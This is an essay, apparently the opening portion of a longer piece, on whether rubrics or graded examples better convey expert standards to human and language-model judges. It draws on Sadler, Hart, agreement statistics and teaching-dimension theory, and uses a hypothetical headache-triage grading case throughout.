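# Worked examples and written criteria as ways to convey expert standards to judges

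## What it means to convey a standard to a judge

An examiner, a physician or a head moderator has time to read only a small part of the work that needs a verdict. Other people or tools must judge the rest, and their verdicts will be consistent only if they apply the expert's standard, not their own. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) describe this problem in online communities. A community can settle a hard case through deliberation, a jury of members or a panel of experts, but they report that at scale the final decision is left to automated tools or paid crowd workers, which leads to inconsistencies and errors.

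An expert can convey a standard by writing down what counts and how much of it good work must have, or by showing examples of work he or she has already judged. Many experts do both. Teachers, lawyers and, more recently, developers who use language models as graders have disagreed about which method works better.

A judge here is any person or language model that scores or compares pieces of work on an expert's behalf. A criterion is a property that counts when judging the work, such as accuracy, while a standard is the level the work must reach to earn a given grade, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The educational researcher Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, called a standard "a designated degree of performance or excellence". Two examiners who agree on every criterion still hold different standards if one passes an essay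 with two factual errors and the other fails it. A rubric is an attempt to put both criteria and standards into words. It lists the criteria and often describes each score level.

Conveying a standard is hard because experienced teachers hold much of their sense of quality as tacit knowledge. Sadler observed that they struggle to describe what they are looking for but have little trouble recognising a fine performance. Some criteria are sharp, such as whether a word is spelled correctly, but others are fuzzy. Originality, for example, varies continuously from none to a great deal, and the term has no fixed meaning outside its context. There are also many criteria. Sadler gathered at least 50 from published schemes for assessing written composition, where the usual list has seven to ten.

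### One standard in four forms

In a hypothetical case, a patient writes to a medical advice service: "The worst headache of my life came on within a minute while I was carrying shopping. I have taken paracetamol. What should I do?" A physician wants judges to score the service's draft answers from 0 to 4, and will release only those that score at least 3.

The medical guidance on sudden, severe headaches is fairly clear. Doctors call an intense headache that peaks in under a minute a thunderclap headache. *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, a Portuguese mnemonic for headache warning signs, cites a multicentre study in which 6.2 per cent of such patients had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) despite showing no neurological signs. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises clinicians to evaluate any sudden headache that peaks within five minutes and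 to consider further investigation or referral. The NHS's *Headaches* is blunter, telling patients to call 999 or go to A&E (the emergency department) if a headache started suddenly and is extremely painful, and not to drive there.

A written criterion for the physician's standard might score how urgently the answer directs the patient to care. An answer earns 0 if it discourages the patient from seeking care, 1 if it suggests a routine appointment, 2 if it urges same-day help from a family doctor, 3 if it sends the patient to emergency care now, and 4 if it also explains why and warns against driving. The criterion is urgency, and the standard for release is a score of at least 3.

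The physician could instead hand over two graded examples, each with a rationale, meaning the stated reason for the score:

- "Ring your GP and ask for an urgent appointment today." Score 2. The advice is prompt but sends the patient to the wrong place, since a sudden and severe headache needs an emergency department.
- "Call 999 or go to A&E now. A headache this sudden needs checking at once." Score 3. The patient will get to the right place in time. It is not a 4, because a patient in severe pain might read it and get into the car.

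A gold answer is one the expert has written or approved as correct or excellent. Here it might read: "Call 999 now, or ask someone to take you to A&E. Do not drive yourself. A headache that reaches full strength this fast can come from bleeding around the brain, and doctors need to rule that out today even if the pain eases. Bring any medicines you take."

A precedent is a past decision on a similar case. Suppose that in March a patient reported a severe headache that struck in the gym and faded over an hour. The service drafted advice to book a GP appointment, and the physician blocked it.

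Each form leaves the judge to guess at something different. A judge with the rubric still has to decide how to score an answer like "go to A&E if the pain gets any worse", which mentions emergency care but makes it conditional. Without their rationales, the two examples would not show whether the second scored higher for its destination, its firmer tone or its extra sentence. The gold answer shows what a 4 looks like but not how far an answer may fall short of it and still be sent. The precedent helps only if the judge decides that the two headaches are alike in the ways that matter. The March headache had faded and this one has not, which strengthens the case for blocking a similar draft. In Chen and Zhang's procedure, the judge makes this decision explicitly by marking each retrieved case as either a precedent or inapplicable.

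### Hart's hat in church

Legal philosophers discussed this choice long before language models existed. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart compared two fathers on the way to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The other takes off his own hat as he enters and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions." Hart treated the stated rule as the model of legislation and the demonstration as a simple analogue of precedent.

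The son who watches has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, moved slowly or put the hat under the seat, and whether the hat may go back on inside. He does this using common sense and his knowledge of what adults think important. The son who hears the rule seems far better off, because the rule states which feature matters and he only has to recognise hats and churches.

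Hart then argued that the gap is much smaller than it looks. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars. Whether it covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates is unclear, and further rules of interpretation cannot remove the doubt, since they also consist of general words. Hart called this open texture. In a borderline case, the person applying the rule can only ask whether the new case is sufficiently like the clear one in the relevant respects, which is how people reason from an example. Hart thought a rule still has one advantage, because its wording sets a tighter and more lasting limit than a precedent does on which features must be considered.

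He also did not think that more careful drafting could close the gap. Rule-makers do not know every combination of facts that will arise, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. Someone who bans cars for the sake of quiet has not yet decided whether to ban a child's electric toy car. The headache rubric has the same problem even though it uses numbers. NICE sets the threshold for a thunderclap headache at five minutes and the usual definition sets it at one minute, but neither threshold settles the case of a patient who woke up with the pain already at its worst.

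Hart also thought the right device depends on the field. A flat rule against killing works because very few circumstances outweigh the killing itself. On the road, "stop, look and listen" is a fair example of due care, but following it does too much harm when a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. The law there therefore sets a general standard of reasonableness and lets courts decide what it requires case by case. On that view, written criteria should work best where one easily identified feature largely determines the verdict, as the referral to emergency care does in the headache case, and worse where many features must be weighed against each other.

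### The same choice in a prompt

With a language model as judge, the experimenter controls every word of the handover. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, write the model's prediction as

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y} P(y \mid x, I, R, E)$$

Here *x* is the piece of work, *I* the task instructions, *R* the rubric and *E* the set of examples, each of which consists of a response, its correct score and a rationale. The model assigns a probability to every possible score *y*, given all of that text, and the prediction is the score with the highest probability. Nothing in the model's weights changes; the handover happens entirely in the prompt. (The formula idealises a little, because many graders draw a score at random from the distribution, so that the same essay can get a 2 on one call and a 3 on the next.)

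To test whether the rubric or the examples convey the standard better, an experiment has to compare a judge given only the rubric (omitting *E*) with one given only the examples (omitting *R*). Without either, the judge relies on its existing notion of quality. This is a useful baseline because a strong model may already treat a thunderclap headache as an emergency, in which case neither the rubric nor the examples will appear to add much. An experimenter can vary the same inputs for human judges, though nobody can write down their probabilities.

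Many experiments vary something other than whether judges receive examples or written criteria. Chu and colleagues, for instance, kept the instructions and the rubric constant and changed only the examples. Their results can inform the choice of examples but cannot show what the rubric contributed.

### Measuring agreement

Experimenters usually test whether a standard has been conveyed by comparing the judge's scores with the expert's on work not used to instruct the judge. For instance, Chu and colleagues split each dataset 3:1:1. They chose examples from the largest part, tuned that choice on one of the smaller parts, and tested on the other.

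Accuracy is the share of items on which judge and expert give exactly the same score. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between them, ignoring its direction. Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ the share that one would expect by chance, given how often judge and expert each use every score, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

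so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Plain kappa treats a 0 in place of a 4 as no worse than a 3 in place of a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa squares each gap first, so large errors cost far more than small ones. It was the most common measure among the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) brought together.

None of these four figures reveals whether a judge is strict or lenient. Suppose the physician and two judges score five draft answers to the headache question:

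| Answer | Physician | Judge S | Judge L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each judge matches the physician on three of the five answers and misses the other two by one point, so both have an accuracy of 0.6 and a mean absolute error of 0.4. The physician used each of the five scores once, so chance agreement is 0.2 and kappa is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The average squared gap between the physician's and the judge's scores is 0.4, compared with 4.0 when every physician score is paired with every judge score, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/4.0 = 0.9 for both judges.

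Judges S and L differ in signed error, the average of the judge's score minus the physician's, which is −0.4 for Judge S and +0.4 for Judge L. With the release threshold at 3, Judge S holds back answer D, which was safe to send. Judge L releases answer C, which leads a patient who may have a bleed around the brain to ring the GP.

Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, call this tendency severity and estimate it separately from the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies their usual model to human and machine ratings of summaries:

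$$\ln \frac{P(k+1)}{P(k)} = q - (s + h + t_k)$$

The left side is the log odds that a judge gives a summary the higher of two neighbouring scores, *k* + 1 instead of *k*, on one dimension of quality. Those odds rise with the summary's overall quality *q* and fall with the judge's severity *s*, the difficulty *h* of scoring well on that dimension, and the height *t* of the step between the two scores. If one judge is one unit more severe than another, the more severe judge's odds of giving the higher score to any given summary are about 37 per cent of the other's.

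Language models differ widely in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.3 to Claude Opus 4.6, score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. Correlation does not reflect this gap, since adding 200 points to every score leaves it unchanged. Reducing the error takes fairly few human-scored essays. Sunkavalli found that adjusting a judge's scores against 30 to 100 of them achieved most of the possible improvement, though it did not remove each judge's particular disagreements about individual essays. An expert's graded work can therefore be used to correct a judge's scores as well as to instruct the judge.

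All of these measures treat the expert's scores as the truth, though those scores can be inconsistent. Sadler noted that teachers' standards shift with the range of work in front of them, and that runs of severity or leniency occur even after they have surveyed the whole batch. When a judge disagrees with an expert, the expert's inconsistency may be partly responsible.

### Three senses of transfer

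Saying that a standard "transfers" can mean any of three things. Usually it means that a judge can apply the standard to new work on the same task. For example, a judge who has seen two graded answers to the headache question scores a third. Most experiments test only this kind of transfer.

Transfer to a new task requires much more of a judge. A judge can do very well on new headache answers and still be useless when the next question is about chest pain or a feverish child. The gold answer about headaches contains little that a judge could match against a reply about a fever. A criterion phrased generally enough ("sends the patient to care as fast as the worst plausible cause requires") at least applies, but the judge must work out what the worst plausible cause is.

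A standard may also have to transfer to a new judge, as when a different nurse or model reads the physician's unchanged materials. Sunkavalli tested this directly for rubrics by keeping the scoring prompt fixed for each language while changing the model. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, severity shifted by more than chance would explain, in one case by 133 points out of 1000. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking of the judges from strict to lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is an identical order) but not in English (0.56). An expert who has tuned a rubric for one model cannot assume that the next version will apply the same standard, and has to check the new version's scores against graded work again.

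## The view that standards need examples

In Sunkavalli's tests, models using the same rubric graded with different severity. Sadler had argued years earlier that human graders also differ in this way, because a rubric's words don't specify the required level of quality exactly and each grader judges it from experience. In his view, an expert who wants others to apply a standard has to show them work that meets it.

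Sadler came to this view gradually. In *Specifying and promulgating achievement standards* (1987), he compared four ways to specify a standard and share it: numerical cut-offs, tacit knowledge, exemplars and verbal descriptions. An exemplar is a graded example that shows a particular level of quality. He favoured combining exemplars with descriptions, but by 2014 he had lost most of his faith in the descriptions.

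### The compromise of 1987

Reaching a precise cut-off, such as 70 marks out of 100, takes less skill on an easy paper than on a hard one. *What do I have to do to get the grade?* (Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2025) explains that England's exam system shifts its grade boundaries slightly each year for this reason. Tacit knowledge has a different weakness, which is that students and new markers can access it only by asking experienced teachers. These teachers keep their sense of quality roughly in common by marking together, and Sadler called the result guild knowledge.

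Descriptions and exemplars both make a standard visible to other people. In Sadler's sample description, good writing has accurate facts, progresses logically from hypothesis to conclusion, and "hangs together well". Teachers can produce such descriptions by grading a pile of work on overall impression and then working out what separates the grades. Exemplars are more concrete, but a single one is misleading because excellent essays differ greatly. With more criteria, students can reach the same grade in more ways, so it takes more exemplars to show the level. In 1989 Sadler still thought that descriptions and exemplars together were a practical way to convey a standard, though neither was enough alone.

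The proposal was influential. Meadows and colleagues find variants of it in school systems around the world, and a Japanese study of Sadler's work, *スタンダード準拠評価論の成立と新たな展開*, lists it among the theoretical origins of marking with rubrics, a practice Sadler later attacked.

### Six anomalies in marking by criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, examined what educators call analytic grading. The grader scores a piece of work on each criterion in a preset list, and a rule combines the scores, usually by weighting and adding them:

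$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the score on criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. In holistic grading, the grader judges the whole work first and finds the reasons afterwards. Sadler argued that the two methods would give many works different grades even if nobody made a mistake. He described six anomalies, which he had refined in conversations with other academics.

Graders form an overall view of an essay as they read, then choose criterion scores to fit it. They seldom read the essay separately for each criterion. Braddock, Lloyd-Jones and Schoer reported in 1963 that novice graders similarly settled on a total from their general impression and then divided the points among the categories.

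A grader's overall judgement of a work can also conflict with the total of its criterion scores. A work the grader finds brilliant may miss the top grade because it isn't outstanding on every criterion, while another may do well on every criterion and still be mediocre. Graders tend to trust their overall judgement, so they often adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it, and they are reluctant to admit this to students or colleagues. Bethan Marshall found in 2000 that school English teachers who relied on their overall judgement in this way saw it as an act of defiance.

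Adding up scores causes part of the problem, because strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. Suppose the physician with the headache question scored draft answers out of 4 for urgency, clarity and kindness. An answer that suggests a routine appointment in clear, kind prose might get 1, 4 and 4. One that sends the patient to emergency care in plainer terms might get 3, 3 and 3. Both total 9, but only the second is safe to send. Sadler gave a similar example of an essay that barely addresses the question, a fault that no amount of polish should offset.

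He suspected that experts often use other rules without knowing it. Under a conjunctive rule, work must reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a grade. Under a disjunctive rule, a high enough level on any one criterion is sufficient. Criteria can also interact, so that two qualities together add more or less than they would separately. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a weighted sum leaves out any interactions within them.

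Sometimes the grader knows that a work deserves more than its total because it excels in some respect that is not on the list. Having promised students that only the listed criteria count, the grader must either ignore the quality or credit it under another heading. Sadler thought such cases were bound to occur because any list of manageable length leaves out most of the possible criteria. Some criteria matter so rarely that nobody would think to list them, and he believed that others cannot be put into words.

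Developers who use language models as graders have had the same problem. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that developers needed criteria to grade a model's outputs but kept changing those criteria as they graded, which they named criteria drift. *RubricCraft* (2026) restates the finding in its strongest form, that some criteria exist only relative to the outputs a person has seen. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool, Attune, whose users look for features shared by works with the same score and for differences between those works and works with other scores. Sadler's teachers were to write their descriptions in much the same way.

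The other three anomalies concern the lists of criteria. Criteria that look distinct when listed can overlap in use, so a grader near the bottom of the list may have already covered everything worth mentioning in the earlier scores. Teachers of the same kind of writing use different lists, and few ask whether one is as valid as another. Finally, graders often agree on a work's overall grade but disagree about its separate criteria. Sadler attributed some of that agreement to arithmetic, since many different combinations of scores produce a middling total.

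He also proposed a demanding test for any list of criteria. A list passes if nobody can find or invent either an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion or a work that is strong on every criterion but not good.

### Why finer wording does not help

In 2014 Sadler examined the language of written standards and concluded that no description, however detailed, can keep an academic standard constant across readers, places and years. A written standard has to name the qualities that count and state how much of each a grade requires, and he found both parts inadequate.

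The qualities are concepts with fuzzy boundaries. Integration, for example, appears in many essay rubrics. If a teacher defines it as how well the parts of an essay join into a whole, it overlaps with focus, progression of ideas and support for assertions, which may be separate criteria in the same rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent units. If Sadler is right, open-ended work can rarely be divided that way.

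The words that rubrics use for amounts, such as "limited", "moderate", "strong" and "excellent", are no more precise. Nothing in the word "moderate" fixes where it begins and ends, so readers set the boundaries by reference to the work they know. A single rubric can seem to fit first-year essays and graduate work equally well because readers adjust the meaning of "excellent" to suit the students in front of them. Meadows and colleagues cite a similar case from South African language teaching, where "awareness of manipulative devices" could describe a child with a nursery rhyme, a newly literate adult reading a slogan or an academic analysing a text.

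Defining "moderate" does not solve the problem, because the definition will contain words such as "mostly", "some" or "generally" that need definitions too. Adding detail cannot end this process, for the reason Hart gave about rules of interpretation. Members of a committee can agree on every word of a description and still hold different standards.

Exams in England offer some support for this view. Cresswell asked in 1987 how an examiner should apply the criterion "use conventional punctuation". How many errors are too many? Does a candidate who never uses inverted commas but otherwise punctuates perfectly meet it? In 1988, officials introduced GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16, and hoped to base grades on such criteria. According to Meadows and colleagues, the criteria in many subjects grew too numerous to manage, and research had already shown that examiners interpreted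 carefully specified criteria differently.

The same difficulty arises when the reader is a language model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where a term has a clear meaning but an unclear boundary. A definition can specify which meaning of "legitimate viewpoint" the author intended, but the model must still decide how to handle a borderline case.

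### The steel ball

Sadler thought that some written standards work. His example was AS/NZS 1337.1:2010, the 109-page Australian and New Zealand standard for eye protection at work. To test a protector for medium impact resistance, a laboratory puts it on a dummy head and fires a steel ball at it. The ball is nominally 6 mm in diameter and travels at 45 to 46.5 metres per second. It strikes the front of each lens, the frame above the lens, and the side of the protector in line with the eyes.

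The conditions for failure are just as exact. A lens fails if it cracks through its whole thickness into two or more pieces, if more than 5 mg of material comes off the side away from the impact, if the ball goes through, or if the ball or any part of the protector touches either of the dummy's eyes. The standard covers other hazards, such as heat and radiation, in separate tests. A protector that fails any test fails overall, however well it does on the others.

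Any competent laboratory will understand "steel", "6 mm" and "5 mg" in the eye-protector standard in the same way, so a laboratory in another country can build the rig years later and get the same results. Judges can't apply "well integrated" to an essay with the same consistency, because the phrase describes neither a physical property nor an amount on a scale with agreed units. Sadler therefore thought the two kinds of standard differed in category, and that educators could not reach the same precision by imitating the eye-protector standard.

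People still have to use judgement before and after the test. A committee had to choose 45 metres per second, and an employer has to decide whether medium impact resistance is enough for a given workshop. Once somebody has chosen a threshold, the written standard conveys it reliably. Parts of the headache rubric are almost as reliable, since most readers will agree on whether an answer sends the patient to emergency care now. They are less likely to agree on whether it explains the reason well enough to deserve a 4.

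### Graded work with reasons attached

Sadler proposed replacing codified standards with an archive of judged work. Each entry consists of a student's work, its grade and an explanation of that grade. Competent judges first agree that a work is, say, definitely a pass but not good enough for a merit. They then explain the decision in whatever words suit that work. Even a word like "flair" is acceptable, because the reader can see in the work what it refers to.

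One triplet cannot convey a standard, so each grade needs several. Sadler compared them to the satellites in a positioning system, which fix a location from different directions. To keep the archive small, he would concentrate on the pass-fail boundary, then on the threshold for the top grade, and leave capable graders to work out the levels in between. The physician's two graded answers to the headache question are triplets of this kind, scored 2 and 3, on either side of the release threshold. Sadler added that graders would need training to use the archive and must consider the task as well as the response, since a good student can produce poor work on a badly designed task.

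Sadler based his case for the archive partly on psychology. People find it hard to hold an absolute level of quality in memory, but they are good at comparing two things of the same kind. A grader with a fixed example can judge whether a new essay is better or worse than that one. Sadler also pointed to biologists, who had long tried to define groups of organisms by strict rules but came to rely on selected specimens with detailed descriptions, and on the trained judgment of people who know the group.

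The archive combines words and examples, as the 1987 compromise did, but the words in a triplet explain one particular work, whereas the 1987 words described a whole class of work. By 2014 Sadler thought that graders could not use a general description to decide whether a new work belonged to the class. He thought adding exemplars did not help, because the description might completely omit the features that made an exemplar good. He also worried that graders would look only for the listed features and overlook a new kind of excellence. He did not recommend examples without words, since he expected graders to learn faster from explanations than by inferring a standard from a large set of graded essays.

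Others take a milder position. Authentic Education's *Intelligent vs thoughtless use of rubrics and models part 1* treats a good rubric as a summary of many samples of work, and calls using rubrics without models the most basic error. On this view, a rubric is still useful, provided its readers can see some of the work it summarises.

### How far the argument reaches

Sadler's argument about vague terms shows that words alone do not fix a threshold, but it does not show that they convey nothing. 3:16 AM's *Vagueness and education* defends the use of exemplars, yet grants that evaluative language has clear cases and clear non-cases, with a long uncertain range between them. It helps a grader to know that support for assertions counts and handwriting does not, and Sadler allowed that written descriptions can indicate which dimensions matter. Given his distinction between standards and criteria,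 his case against words is strong for standards but much weaker for criteria.

His best reply is that a grade depends on the level of work the grader has in mind, so graders can disagree even about the clear cases. An essay that is plainly excellent to a first-year tutor may be ordinary to someone who examines doctoral theses. This is a problem when graders come from different backgrounds, but the rubric's author can reduce it by stating whose work the rubric is for. The remaining vagueness does more harm when more works fall near a boundary, and the only way to find out how many do is to grade them.

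Rubric writers can also make vague words more precise. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends checklists, measurable thresholds and decision rules, such as counting an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. That rule is easy to apply because it replaces clarity with something simpler, but Sadler could answer that a muddled paragraph may contain both a definition and an example. The guide also accepts the use of examples of what does and does not qualify to clarify subjective terms, which is consistent with part of Sadler's argument. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that several descriptors in the Estonian essay rubric require subjective interpretation, which is difficult for both human raters and automated systems. It still recommends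 writing clearer and more detailed rubrics, which Sadler thought could not solve the problem.

The argument from unlisted criteria is easily answered by adding the missing criteria to the list. Some of what looks tacit is already written down. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) uses a writing assignment whose instructor graded with a private rubric that went beyond the public one, so the criteria hidden from students had still been put into words. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) notes that official band descriptors already record part of what teachers know, although teachers' sense of what counts as "sufficient" evidence is closer to tacit knowledge and develops through repeated marking.

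Sadler would reply that a surprising work can always show that the list is incomplete, and that changing the list during marking is unfair to students who relied on the old one. This unfairness matters a great deal in a university but hardly at all to a physician screening draft answers. Not every late addition belongs on the list, either. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether people who revise their criteria have discovered something that matters or are reacting to peculiarities of the outputs they happened to see.

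The mismatch between the overall judgement and the sum of the criterion scores is mainly an argument against adding the scores. The physician could write a one-sentence conjunctive rule that no answer scoring below 3 for urgency may go out, whatever its other merits. Sadler doubted that more elaborate rules would be practical, because they would have to be so sophisticated. His doubt is reasonable when many criteria interact, but one or two exceptions may often be enough. He also set aside rubrics that describe each grade as a whole, and acknowledged that his objections to adding do not apply to a grader who makes an overall judgement after reviewing the criterion scores.

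A more awkward finding for Sadler is that simple formulas have sometimes matched or beaten experts in studies of expert judgement, in some cases with equal weights on every factor. Sadler replied that those studies could check judgements against an outside fact, such as a later test result, but that no such fact exists for a grade. When the aim is to reproduce one expert's verdicts, however, the verdicts themselves can serve as the check. Sadler considered this too, and one of his objections was that the weights would then come from the data, when students ought to know them in advance. This objection does not apply in the physician's case, because draft answers are being scored rather than students' work, so one can test how well a list of criteria reproduces the expert's scores.

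Sadler's argument also covers only open-ended work with no single correct answer, such as essays, design projects and clinical consultations. He excluded tasks where measurable criteria fully define quality, such as devising a method for solving a class of technical problems, which graders can judge by whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. He could fairly answer that experts most need help in judging open-ended work, but much of that work also has parts that don't take judgement to assess. A consultation report, for example, has a word count and a referencing style that anyone can check, as well as an argument that takes judgement, and his case for examples applies only to the report's argument.

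It is less clear how often any of this changes a grade. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) analysed 93 excerpts from 27 publications and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdote or personal experience. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* adds, in its summary of the review, that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve rather than to award grades, which offers little reassurance to an expert whose standard will be used for grading.

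Sadler's 2009 paper is open to the same complaint, since conversations with colleagues can show that the anomalies occur but not how common they are. He also acknowledged that holistic graders mark a middling essay down after a run of good ones and let their knowledge of a student affect the grade. He wrote that the faults of preset criteria do not by themselves justify holistic grading. His proposal for triplets was also theoretical, and he reported no trial in which graders who used them agreed more closely than graders with a rubric.

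## The view that standards should be written down

Each grade in Sadler's archive would come with an explanation, and supporters of written criteria think the explanation conveys most of the standard. A piece of work has many features, and a criterion names the one that earned the grade, which the grade alone does not show. Criteria can also apply to work unlike anything the expert has graded. Other people can read and dispute them, and the expert can change one without grading new examples.

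### Sixty-four possible standards

The physician's gold answer to the headache question has six useful features. It tells the patient to go to emergency care now, suggests asking someone for a lift, warns against driving, explains the danger, says that doctors need to check the patient even if the pain eases, and tells the patient to bring any medicines. Suppose that an answer passes only if it has every feature the physician requires, and that the judge knows the six features but not which ones are required. Each feature is either required or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible standards, ranging from one that requires no features and passes every answer to one that requires all six.

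If the physician shows the judge the gold answer marked "pass", even along with a hundred others like it, the judge learns nothing about which of the 64 standards is right, because an answer with all six features passes under all of them.

Now suppose the physician has tightened the release rule and requires both the referral to emergency care and the warning against driving. Three examples identify this standard:

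| Example | Features of the answer | Verdict | Standards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency care and driving warning only | Pass | 4 |
| 2 | Everything except the driving warning | Fail | 2 |
| 3 | Everything except emergency care | Fail | 1 |

The first answer passes without the other four features, so the physician doesn't require any of them. That leaves four possible standards, which require both remaining features, only one or the other, or neither. The second answer lacks only the driving warning and fails, so the physician requires the warning. The third lacks only the part about emergency care and also fails, so the physician requires that too.

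An answer with *k* of the six features passes under the 2ᵏ standards that require no feature it lacks. If the physician passes it, those 2ᵏ standards remain possible. If the physician fails it, the other 64 − 2ᵏ remain. A pass for an answer with two features leaves 4 standards, and a fail for an answer with five leaves 32. A fail for an answer with none of the features leaves 63, so it is almost as uninformative as a perfect answer. The most useful examples are answers that barely pass and answers that fail because they lack a single required feature.

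Passing examples also cannot rule out looser standards, however many the judge sees. Every answer that passes has both required features, so it would also pass under a standard that required only one of them or neither. Randomly chosen passing examples are also slow to show which features are optional. If good answers contain each of the four optional features 80 per cent of the time, independently, there is only about a 20 per cent chance that a judge who has seen five random passes has seen every optional feature missing at least once. After ten, the chance is about 63 per cent. The first example in the table is enough by itself to show that all four features are optional.

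### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how many examples a helpful teacher needs for many kinds of rule. They start from a set *C* of rules that the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a rule *c* is a set of labelled examples that fits *c* and no other rule in *C*. The teaching dimension is

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

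where *T*(*c*) contains all the teaching sequences for *c* and |*τ*| is the number of examples in one of them. One finds the shortest sequence for each rule and then takes the longest of these, which belongs to the rule that is hardest to teach.

The sequence must work for any learner who considers only rules that fit the examples. Goldman and Kearns imposed this condition to prevent collusion. Without it, the physician and the judge could number the 64 standards in advance, and the physician could convey number 17 by sending an answer 17 words long.

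They proved that if the rule requires *r* out of *n* known features, the shortest sequence has min(*r* + 1, *n*) examples, which gives three for two features out of six. Their proof uses a bare pass followed by versions of it that each lack one required feature. Fewer examples cannot work, because each failing answer can prove at most one feature necessary, and the learner needs a pass to rule out the standard that demands everything. (When the rule does demand everything, the pass is unnecessary.)

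The number of optional features does not affect how many examples are needed. With 50 known features, as many as in Sadler's collection of criteria for written work, there would be more than a quadrillion possible standards, but three well-chosen examples would still identify a standard that required two features.

Contrasting examples can therefore convey much of what a rule would, and the argument that examples leave a standard open to interpretation applies mainly to examples chosen without contrast. Supporters of written criteria can reasonably reply that the physician has to know which features matter to compose the three examples, and that an expert who knows this can write the rule in one line.

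An expert with tacit knowledge, as Sadler describes it, may be unable to state a rule but still able to reveal it through verdicts on examples. Someone else could take the gold answer, remove one feature at a time and ask the physician to pass or fail each of the six versions. The physician would fail the two versions that lacked a required feature and pass the other four, and the judge could then write the rule down. This would work only if somebody had thought of the right features to remove.

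### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the judge knows which features might matter, that the rule is all-or-nothing, and that the expert's verdicts contain no errors. The first assumption seldom holds for real examples. Answers also differ in length, tone and layout, and the judge may suspect that any of these affected the verdict, as Hart's son wondered whether his father's use of his left hand mattered. The three examples work only if the judge can set such differences aside.

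Other kinds of rule need more examples. If the physician can forbid features as well as require them, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible standards, and a rule about two features needs four examples instead of three, by Goldman and Kearns's result. If answers can pass in more than one way, the number of examples grows with the number of ways and the number of features in each. Examples can show that another way exists but not that the list is complete, so the judge must also know in advance how many ways there are. A physician who writes the standard down can state that the list is complete by using the word "only".

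Exceptions are even harder to teach by example. Goldman and Kearns describe a set of rules in which one rule passes every case and each of the others passes every case but one. To teach the rule with no exceptions, the teacher has to show the learner every case, because any case left out might be the exception. In a written standard, the teacher can simply write "no exceptions". If the physician's rule could combine the six features in any way, the judge would need verdicts on all 64 possible combinations.

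Where quality varies by degree, examples have to show the limits. Goldman and Kearns found that a teacher needs up to 2 + 2*d* examples to convey a rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on each of *d* scales, or eight examples for three scales. Two are passes at opposite corners of the acceptable range, and the rest are fails, one just outside each limit. Sadler's plan to take most of his graded work from near the pass-fail boundary makes sense for the same reason.

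A wrong verdict can do damage that nobody notices. If the physician carelessly passed the second example in the table, the three verdicts would fit exactly one standard, which requires only emergency care, and the judge would have no sign of the mistake. If that standard were written down, a colleague reading it could at least see that the driving warning was missing.

### Judges who fill the gaps themselves

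A person or language model faced with ambiguous examples settles on one standard that seems natural rather than keeping all 64 in mind. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models clearly preferred some features to others, such as a text's sentiment to its punctuation. Adding a written instruction could move them towards the other feature, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. These results come from GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

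More recent evidence comes from Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. They showed models pairs of countries and sports without stating how the two were related, then asked for the sport that belonged with a new country. Some sets of pairs fitted several relations, while others pointed to one. The test questions and the number of examples were the same in both conditions. This is how often Qwen-235B, a large open-weight model, answered correctly:

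| Number of examples | Ambiguous pairs | Identifying pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% |

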